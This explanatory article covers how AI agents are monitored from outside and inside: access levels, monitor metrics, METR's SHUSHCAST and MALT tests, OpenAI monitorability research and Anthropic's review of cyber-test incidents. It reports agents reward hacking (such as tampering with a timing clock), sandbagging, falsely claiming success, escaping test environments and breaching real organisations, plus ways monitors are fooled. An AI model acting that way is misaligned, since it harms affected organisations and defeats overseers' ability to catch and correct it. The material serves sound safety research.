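# Black-box and white-box monitoring of AI agents, and why outside evaluators seldom use interpretability

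## What a monitor can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes. Monitoring an agent means checking its work for problems such as stolen data, sabotaged code or an attempt to switch off its own oversight. Black-box monitoring uses the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls and, where available, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. White-box monitoring uses the numbers the model computes internally, either by reading them or by changing them and observing the effect. It draws on interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

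A company that builds a model can use both black-box and white-box monitoring, but outsiders usually cannot. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often work through black-box interaction with a deployed system, while internal teams may have full access. *Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says that the vast majority of current evaluations are black-box.

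Three outside evaluators are especially prominent. METR, a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing unintended goals while hiding the fact. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and their safeguards, and also partners with and funds METR.

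### One step, and what remains of it

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, gives a small example of an agent. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model thinks, calls a weather tool, receives the result (20°C and sunny) and answers.

The surrounding program joins the standing instructions, the user's request and any earlier messages into one text, the context window. The model reads this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called activations. It uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. In a reasoning model, the first tokens generated form the chain of thought, the written reasoning, and later tokens form the tool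 call. The program recognises the call, runs the tool outside the model and adds the result to the context window, where the model reads it and continues.

Very little of what a monitor could see survives by default. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the traces of an AI system by how fast they disappear. Activations disappear first, because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request, and recovering them usually requires equipment installed beforehand. The assembled context window disappears next, unless the operator logs it. Tool calls and their results last if the surrounding program logs them, which is increasingly common but not guaranteed. The model's weights, the fixed parameters that training produced, are far more stable, and the training data and the records of how the model was made are the most stable.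 The developer of a closed model usually keeps all of these private.

One reason to discard activations is their size. Meta's Llama 70B has 80 layers with a vector of 8,192 numbers at each, so a single token produces about 655,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes a number. A step of a thousand tokens produces 1.3 gigabytes of activations but only a few kilobytes of text. The text and the weights determine the activations, so a developer that has kept the complete text and the same version of the model can run the text through again and recompute them approximately. An outsider who holds only the transcript (the record of instructions, messages, tool calls and results) cannot do this.

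### Levels of access

How much of an agent's step an outsider can examine depends on the access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The table uses the same categories but gives the weights a separate row.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it adds | Class |
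|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Replies and tool calls, sometimes a summary of the reasoning | Tests of behaviour | Black-box |
| Raw chain of thought | The complete written reasoning | Help in telling a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real limit | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | The model's odds for each possible next token | Firmer estimates from fewer runs | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the evaluator's own data | A way to draw out abilities that prompts leave hidden | Grey-box |
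| Activations and gradients | The internal vectors, and how the output would shift if a number inside changed | Probes (small classifiers that read activations) and direct experiments on the internals | Grey-box if limited, white-box if full |
| Full weights | The parameters themselves | Any experiment, on the evaluator's own machines | White-box |

A developer can let an evaluator see a model's activations without sharing its weights. An interface could return the activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

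Ordinary customers of closed models have been losing the kinds of access in the middle rows of the table. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, has listed token probabilities among the features that the reasoning models do not support, and a programmer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the same effect from OpenAI's own interface. OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, and according to its *Deprecations*, even active customers can start no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Some evaluators have negotiated more access than customers get, but Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

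Further rows are not necessarily equally useful. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small classifiers to spot lies told by four open-weight models. They gave the classifiers first the reply text, then token probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. The first hidden layer they added made the biggest difference, and layers further from the output added little. More access did not always help the classifiers spot kinds of lie that were absent from their training data.

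### Why reading the chain of thought counts as black-box

The raw chain of thought counts as black-box access, even though the public cannot read it. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its newest models return no thinking text unless the customer asks for it. Customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and requests to reproduce it in the reply may be refused. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers can request summaries but cannot see the raw text. They can see how many reasoning tokens they have paid for, and in one of the guide's sample responses the hidden reasoning makes up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens.

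The labels "black-box" and "white-box" describe the kind of evidence a monitor uses. A chain of thought is text that the model generates token by token, just like its reply, so anyone who has it can read it without tools for looking inside the model. The developer hides it as a product decision, and can show it to one evaluator without exposing any activations. An evaluator who reads the raw reasoning therefore has privileged access but is still doing black-box work.

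Usage varies. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, reserve "black-box" for monitors that see only messages, tool calls and outputs. They remove the chain of thought first because written reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and because future models may not reason in readable text. Such a monitor is an action-only monitor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in another way, for a company that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs, prompts and tool records. None of that material comes from inside the model, so a monitor that reads it is still a black-box monitor.

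### Information about the model and its safeguards

An evaluator also needs information that querying the agent cannot reveal. If an agent fails a dangerous task, the cause may be a lack of ability or a line in its standing instructions, and the evaluator needs to see those instructions to tell which. Charnock and colleagues classify such information separately from access to the model, and divide it into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. Disclosure in each category can range from minimal to extensive. In one case of minimal disclosure, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the most extensive disclosure, an evaluator would get the full internal reports and the exact thresholds at which the safety filters act.

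*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction with the term "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and internal evaluation results. Someone can have either kind of access without the other. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine every activation while knowing almost nothing about its training data, and an evaluator with only an ordinary interface could still receive detailed documentation of the company's monitors.

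### Testing, monitoring in use, and checking a monitor

In testing before release, outside evaluators give the agent tasks in a closed-off environment and study the transcripts. They choose the situations, so they can make bad behaviour far more likely than in ordinary use, and they can read a suspicious run in full. They are usually short of time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

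When an agent is in use, its developer or the company that deploys it monitors real work as it arrives, most of it harmless. Storf and colleagues distinguish monitors that can block an action before it happens, monitors that flag a finished task for a person to review, and searches through old logs. A white-box monitor that blocks actions has to run alongside the model, so for a closed model only whoever hosts the weights can run it.

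An outside evaluator may also be asked to test whether the developer's own monitor works, by trying to get bad actions past it or measuring how often it raises an alarm. Information about safeguards matters most for this job. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with design details, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. An evaluator can also test a white-box monitor this way, by sending it test cases and reading its alarms, without examining the model's activations.

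### Measuring how well a monitor works

Most monitors give each case a suspicion score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that an operator picks. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so one means little without the other.

Researchers often sum up a monitor in a number that needs no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

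$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{bad}} > S_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{bad}} = S_{\text{harmless}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Bad steps are rare in real use, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose an agent service runs 1,000,000 steps, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 80 of the bad steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 10,079 alarms would need about 840 hours to find the 80 real ones, and the monitor would still have missed 20 bad steps. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one harmless step in 12,500.

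Test results can hide this. Storf and colleagues tested their monitors on 7,500 agent runs, half of them bad. If a monitor had the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate on such a set, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. They account for this by concentrating on performance at low false-positive rates, since even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm the people who review its alarms.

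False-positive rates also differ depending on whether they are measured per step or per task. Reviewers deal with tasks, and each step in a task can set off an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes about 40% over a harmless ten-step task if the errors are independent. Under the same assumption, a 1% rate per step gives a harmless hundred-step task a 63% chance of at least one alarm. Errors within a task probably cluster, which would lower these figures, and the per-step rate alone isn't enough to determine the per-task rate.

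A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss misbehavior when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Gao monitored an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, just after it had read a tool result containing a malicious instruction. A probe on the agent's activations had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction, over ten attempts at each case. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set in advance so that at most 5% of cases would produce a false alarm, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable. It is a poor measure of how the probe scores the few highest-scoring harmless attempts, which force the usable threshold up. The sample of 38 cases was small, just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, and the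 result was not typical of the paper. On a set of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the cases at its 5% setting, which is useful but much lower than the AUROC might suggest.

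## How text monitors read an agent's transcript

A text monitor is a language model that reads the transcript of another model's run and scores how suspicious the run looks. Anyone who has the transcript and a paid account for a capable model can build one. The builder has to decide what text to show the monitor, what to ask it, how high a score should raise an alarm, and who examines the alarms.

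In SHUSHCAST, a prototype evaluation published in January 2026, METR gave each agent an ordinary main task and a hidden side task, then tested whether a monitor that knew only about the main task would notice the side task. The six main tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and ranged from looking up a vote count on Wikipedia to a machine-learning exercise that takes a person several hours. The nine side tasks would take a person between about 10 seconds and 2 hours. Some were trivial, such as copying a line of text into a file, and a few looked like the start of an attack, such as installing a package with a known severe vulnerability. The side tasks stood in for sabotage, which an agent would also have to fit inside work that looks normal.

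### From transcript to alarm

The monitor can read the agent's reasoning, its actions or both. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared giving the monitor only the chain of thought, only the tool calls and final answer, or the whole transcript. The researchers generally use the whole transcript in practice. In SHUSHCAST, the monitor received the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task.

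A monitor can't process a transcript that doesn't fit into its context window. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this way on 23% of SHUSHCAST runs and DeepSeek R1 on 8.7%. METR scored each failure as zero, so these unread transcripts counted as harmless. Most of the failures came from transcripts that included the agent's reasoning, which made them longer. For its MALT dataset, described below, METR instead split transcripts into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor always had the task in context. However, misconduct spread over several chunks may look innocent in each.

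Under the SHUSHCAST prompt, the monitor must decide whether the agent pursued any task other than the one it was assigned. The prompt gives examples, such as writing backdoors into code, and excludes simple refusals and any behaviour that the assigned task requires, even if it involves hacking. These exceptions are necessary because in one group of main tasks the agent has to extract a secret from another model, but they also let the monitor excuse behaviour it has noticed. GPT-4o, acting as monitor, spotted an agent running a tool that searches for security holes but decided that this could be part of the main task. METR found it relatively common for the monitor to describe odd behaviour correctly but not consider it suspicious enough.

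Researchers can also tune a prompt automatically. Storf and colleagues had strong models write synthetic transcripts from plain-language descriptions of scheming, then used the transcripts to tune monitors that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They evaluated the monitors on more realistic runs, using executable tests to determine whether the agent had misbehaved. Synthetic transcripts avoid the need for real examples of scheming, which are scarce. But a monitor tuned on them learns another model's idea of scheming, so it is important to evaluate it on realistic runs too.

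The monitor then gives a score, which SHUSHCAST's prompt defines as the probability that the agent pursued something else. That number can't be taken literally. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the alarm threshold that kept false positives at 5% was 0.12, so a run could raise an alarm even if its score implied that it was very probably innocent. In the MALT tests, which used a scale from 0 to 10, METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, though GPT-5 did better than the others. If most scores are 0 or 10, an operator can do little to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold.

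To set the thresholds, METR ran the agents on main tasks alone and chose the score at which the monitor flagged 5% of these innocent runs. With 120 such runs, the threshold depends mostly on the six highest scores, which made it a large source of error. When METR resampled its data but kept the thresholds fixed, the confidence intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When it recalculated the thresholds each time, some intervals widened to about 50 points. A stricter threshold requires far more data. For six innocent runs to score above a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate, an evaluator would need 6,000 innocent runs in total. These runs also have to resemble the work that the monitor will watch later, or the measured rate won't apply to that work.

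Finally, a person reviews what the monitor flagged. METR estimates that its researchers can handle a false-positive rate of around 5% during a typical evaluation. At that rate, an evaluation with a thousand harmless runs would produce only about fifty false alarms, but the same rate would be impractical for a service with a million steps.

Developers' own monitoring has more stages, and a harmful run can be missed at any of them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how companies check the agents they use for their own work. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how many get past the later filters to a human reviewer. The share finally caught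 could be much lower than the share flagged. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter passes on 80% of those and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, the whole process catches about 65%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

### What the monitors caught

With GPT-5 as the agent, the SHUSHCAST monitors caught 52% of successful side tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access, a gain of 28 percentage points. The summary at the top of METR's post still gives a gain of over 50 points for the same comparison. That fits the rates of 30% and 88% that METR reported before a correction in July 2026. The summary seems not to have been updated, so the 28-point figure is the one to use.

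For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reasoning made much less difference, raising the catch rate from 72% to 78%. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning from OpenAI but only summaries of Claude's, which may have left out what the monitors needed. Or the monitors may already have caught Claude so often that the reasoning could add little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The GPT-5 and Claude figures also come from different sets of runs, so the two agents' catch rates aren't directly comparable.

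These catch rates are averages over strong and weak monitors. GPT-5, the best monitor, caught nearly every run with the longer and more conspicuous side tasks. Most of the side tasks it missed were ones the agent could work out in its reasoning, leaving only a short answer to write down. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could catch all of these from the actions alone, because the actions contain so little evidence.

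METR ranks models by time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more, and agents with longer ones went undetected more often. When the agents' reasoning was hidden, an agent's chance of success rose with the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a new, powerful model with an older, more trusted one.

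The monitors in SHUSHCAST might do worse against a more careful agent, though. METR had not trained the agents for the task or done much to bring out their best performance, and most of them behaved conspicuously.

SHUSHCAST uses made-up side tasks, while METR used MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to test monitors on two kinds of misconduct that can directly spoil an evaluation. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or ignoring its rules. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. In 103 of them, a model reward hacked without prompting. In another 1,505, METR had instructed the model to misbehave, mostly in ways that resemble sandbagging. Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 transcripts were harmless, and another 8,229 are presumed harmless, with an expected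 labelling error of 6%. The monitoring results use only reviewed transcripts.

The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 87% and 78% of cases, respectively, at a 5% false-positive rate. Hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking because the cheating usually shows in the code, though few of these runs had visible reasoning to hide. It made sandbagging harder to detect because a model that fails on purpose can take exactly the same actions as one that fails honestly, so the difference may show only in the reasoning.

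The sandbagging result has a large caveat, because METR found no natural examples of the more severe kinds and instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce them. Claude kept mentioning in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, so METR had a second model edit those remarks, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage" to "I want to sabotage". The monitors were therefore looking for acted misconduct, with reasoning that was rather open about the intent to sabotage. METR concludes that evaluators shouldn't rely on transcript monitoring to catch sandbagging, because a sophisticated case could look just like a weaker model doing its best.

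Monitors missed some obvious misbehaviour. In one run, the agent was asked to make a piece of code faster, but instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The change was in plain view, with a comment beside it, but the monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of zero and praised the agent's legitimate optimisations. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used other methods to find several obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had missed.

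### Comparing how readable different models are

A catch rate depends on the agent as well as the monitor. If the same monitor catches one model more often than another, the first model may reveal more in its text, or its misconduct may have been cruder. Guan and colleagues wanted to track whether models are becoming easier or harder to monitor, so they defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour. The agent's reasoning doesn't have to be a complete or truthful account of the model's computation, as long as a monitor can use it to predict that property.

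The difficulty is knowing the right answer without relying on the text. Guan and colleagues built three types of test, each with its own way of establishing that answer.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and measures how the model's answers shift. A typical change is to add "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D" to a multiple-choice question. The monitor then has to judge whether the hint influenced the answer. Nobody can be sure about any single run, because the model might have chosen D anyway, but the two sets of answers give a minimum. If the model picks the hinted option in a share $p_1$ of runs with the hint and $p_0$ without it, the hint must account for at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

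$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a model guesses among four options without the hint, so $p_0$ is 25%. With the hint, it follows the suggestion 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so $p_1$ is 85%. Then $R$ is 0.60/0.85, or about 71%. A monitor receives a perfect recall score if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the runs with the hinted answer, no matter which runs those are. This is lenient, because the hint was responsible for 94% of those answers in this example. The two percentages are closer when the model would almost never give the hinted answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

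Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Experts list the theorems that any valid solution to a maths or physics problem has to use. If the model gets the right answer, it has almost certainly used one of those routes, and the monitor has to find it in the text. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model used a valid route, because it may have chosen one and then made an arithmetic error. These tests therefore measure only recall.

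In an outcome-property test, the result itself shows what the agent did. For example, the agent gets a programming task with requirements that are impossible to meet. If its code passes the task's tests anyway, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of that. Outcome-property tests come closest to what an evaluator wants to know, but they depend heavily on correct labels. If the task turns out to be solvable, an honest solution is labeled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly clears the agent is scored as wrong.

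Guan and colleagues score monitors with a quantity called g-mean², the product of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

On g-mean², a coin flip scores 0.25, a perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0 despite its perfect recall. The intervention tests use the more lenient form of recall and combine the false-positive rates from the runs with and without the hint. In process tests, the second factor is 1. The main advantage of g-mean² is that it doesn't change with the amount of misconduct. More familiar measures such as accuracy rise or fall when an agent misbehaves more often, even if the monitor is as good as before, which would make comparisons between models meaningless.

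For the same reason, g-mean² is a poor guide to whether a monitor is usable. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.79, the same as one with 89% recall and an 11% false-positive rate. On ordinary traffic, where nearly every step is harmless, the second would raise about eleven times as many false alarms. Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors to a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and they expect the rate there to be lower than in their tests.

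Across the suite, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and final answer, and a monitor that read everything did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In one group of tasks, the agent's tools were broken and the agent had to admit that it couldn't finish. Some agents claimed success instead, and the monitors missed some of these lies, probably because an agent can tell such a simple lie without reasoning about it first. Monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model had sided with the user out of sycophancy.

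OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a weak monitor improved when it was allowed to reason for longer, and improved faster if it could read the agent's chain of thought. A cheap monitor with good evidence can therefore perform closer to an expensive one. Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", and reading the reasoning behind its reply also helped. Reading the reply alone helped less, because the models were less forthcoming to the user than in their reasoning. An operator can ask such questions afterward, and only about runs that deserve a closer look. All the monitors in these tests were OpenAI models, which might read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily than that of a competitor's models.

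### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

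The review had missed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The incident had been missed because the AI agent used in the first search for relevant runs overlooked these transcripts, not because a monitor had read and misjudged them.

Finding the fourth incident prompted Anthropic to widen the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

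Two-stage searches like this make it practical to cover so much text, but the second-stage model can assess only what the first stage passes on. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small test of recall, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. Because the search targeted internet access, it also gives little assurance about misconduct that happened entirely inside a test environment.

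All of these incidents were detected after the fact, the fourth one months late. Anthropic therefore replayed the first three to see which of its monitors would have caught them. One was an offline monitor, which reviews actions after they have happened. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt, followed by a second filter. Another was the auto mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This classifier can deny an action before it runs.

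| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions; about 50% with the reasoning removed | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | 7% |

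The Mythos 5 result conflicts with the evidence above that reasoning helps monitors. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a real public registry, and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this claim, but flagged half the actions when it was not shown the reasoning. Reasoning did help with the internal research model, whose user messages, tool calls and results raised no alarm. The monitor would likely have missed that incident if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning.

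An operator can't know in advance which kind of case is coming. One response is to run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate if either raises an alarm, though this produces more false positives. Guan and colleagues similarly suggest combining monitors that see different parts of the transcript, after finding a few cases while monitoring OpenAI's training runs where text in the agent's final response had fooled the monitor.

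The low figure for the auto-mode classifier on the internal model may come from the classifier's prompt, which instructed it not to block the intended parts of normal hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks the run looked unusually like one of these exercises. New monitors that Anthropic built to block escapes from test environments reliably caught the behaviour in the replays. Anthropic built them after the first incidents came to light, so this was a much easier test than catching a new kind of failure would be.

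### Why written reasoning is informative

Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers. If the reward depends on the answer alone, training favours whatever reasoning leads to a good answer, and leaving incriminating steps out of the text earns no extra reward. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a private space where the model isn't punished for what it thinks.

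The usual objection to monitoring a model's written reasoning is that models leave things out. Anthropic gave Claude questions it couldn't answer, along with clues that gave away the answers, and found that its reasoning often didn't mention the clues. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that this matters less than it seems to, because the clues were so easy that the model could use them without writing anything down. Planning sabotage is harder, according to the paper, and a model that needs to write in order to think will leave a record.

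To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for maths problems that the models couldn't solve. It classed a clue as requiring reasoning for a given model if that model could work it out without reasoning at most 1% of the time. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate monitor, which wasn't given information about whether there had been a clue, detected clue use in 99.3% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The monitor also caught about 99% of cases in which the clue was so easy that the model needed no reasoning to work it out, even though the model often didn't mention these clues.

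This evidence is strong but narrow. The models ignored many of the clues unless pushed, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues, which could also have made them mention the clues more often. Using a leaked answer to a maths problem is also easy to spot because the answer appears without a derivation, whereas sabotage may leave no such gap for a monitor to notice.

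The Mythos 5 incident shows a different problem. The model recorded its plans in detail, so a reader could follow what it was doing, but the reader couldn't trust its explanation of why the attack was acceptable. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and described the model as believing that it was in a simulation, but further tests made the company doubt this. Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in about 1% of its actions.

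Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. If the model had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed how often it went ahead. Telling the model bluntly that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, so its beliefs had some effect. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own words.

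### Why it may not last

The most immediate threat to outside monitoring is that developers already show summaries instead of the raw reasoning. A monitor can't recover an incriminating sentence that a summary dropped. When Guan and colleagues compared models from different companies, they had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series because their raw reasoning wasn't available. Full access can also come with conditions. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 transcripts it obtained with visible reasoning.

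Training can also damage the reasoning itself. Most obviously, penalising a model for writing about misconduct may teach it to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning but still commit it. OpenAI avoids directly rewarding or punishing the content of the reasoning during reinforcement learning, but Guan and colleagues list several indirect pressures. Length limits encourage the model to compress its reasoning, and rewards for how the final answer looks can also change how the model reasons.

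They tested whether their suite would detect such damage by deliberately causing it in models the size of o4-mini. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chain of thought became much shorter, eventually containing single filler words such as "Weasel", and its monitorability collapsed. They trained another model to avoid three topics, including reward hacking. The damage was small and showed up in only one of the 13 evaluations. That is reassuring if it means that training against a few topics has only limited effects, but a developer with less varied tests could easily have missed the damage.

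Ordinary training looked better. In two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, with a noticeable dip midway through the second run. OpenAI concluded in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but warned that much larger runs still might. Two runs are too few to settle whether reinforcement learning reduces monitorability.

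Some researchers are trying to train models to reason more openly. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a frozen copy of the model answers prompts that contain an intervention, such as a hint. The copy also receives extra information that encourages it to say in its reasoning how it used the hint, or that it rejected it. Another language model discards examples that are unclear, contradict the final answer or reveal the extra information, and the original model then trains on the rest. The method teaches disclosure by example, without relying on reinforcement learning. However, it still trains on the content of the reasoning, and a model could learn to describe hints in the expected way without becoming more open about things the examples didn't cover.

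The last threat is that models are improving. A model can hide only the reasoning it can do without writing, and larger models can do more computation per token. One of METR's clues that today's model must reason through in writing may be easy enough for a later model to work out without writing. The nearly perfect record on difficult clues would then apply to fewer and fewer tasks.

OpenAI examined this by training a family of models, with the computing power used for initial training varying by a factor of about a hundred, and comparing them at different levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation and slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and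 one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. A developer can decide to accept this tradeoff, but an outside evaluator has to work with whichever model the developer chose and whatever part of its reasoning the developer is willing to show.

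## How METR examines agents and the systems that watch them

METR tests models before release, assesses how companies use AI internally, investigates incidents and reviews companies' risk reports. Its access ranges from two weeks of querying a model through its API to several weeks of working inside a company.

### Testing a model before release

METR's latest pre-release evaluation, published on 9 November 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) used API access and some information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It relied mainly on one test and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The test, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought it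 unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development (R&D).

In September, METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the time that the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It gave the model five tasks, including the speedrun and a set of rated arguments that tests conceptual reasoning. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended) or set out to check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's safety policies.

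Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model's R&D ability at or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1, and far below the level needed to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and says external testing was consistent with its conclusions. But an outside evaluator can learn only a limited amount about the pace of research inside a company by giving tasks to its model.

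For that reason, METR also asks the developer for information. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge about earlier models and trends. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI R&D. METR supplemented this with its own tests, including Sunlight, in which the agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. METR could see the model's reasoning throughout.

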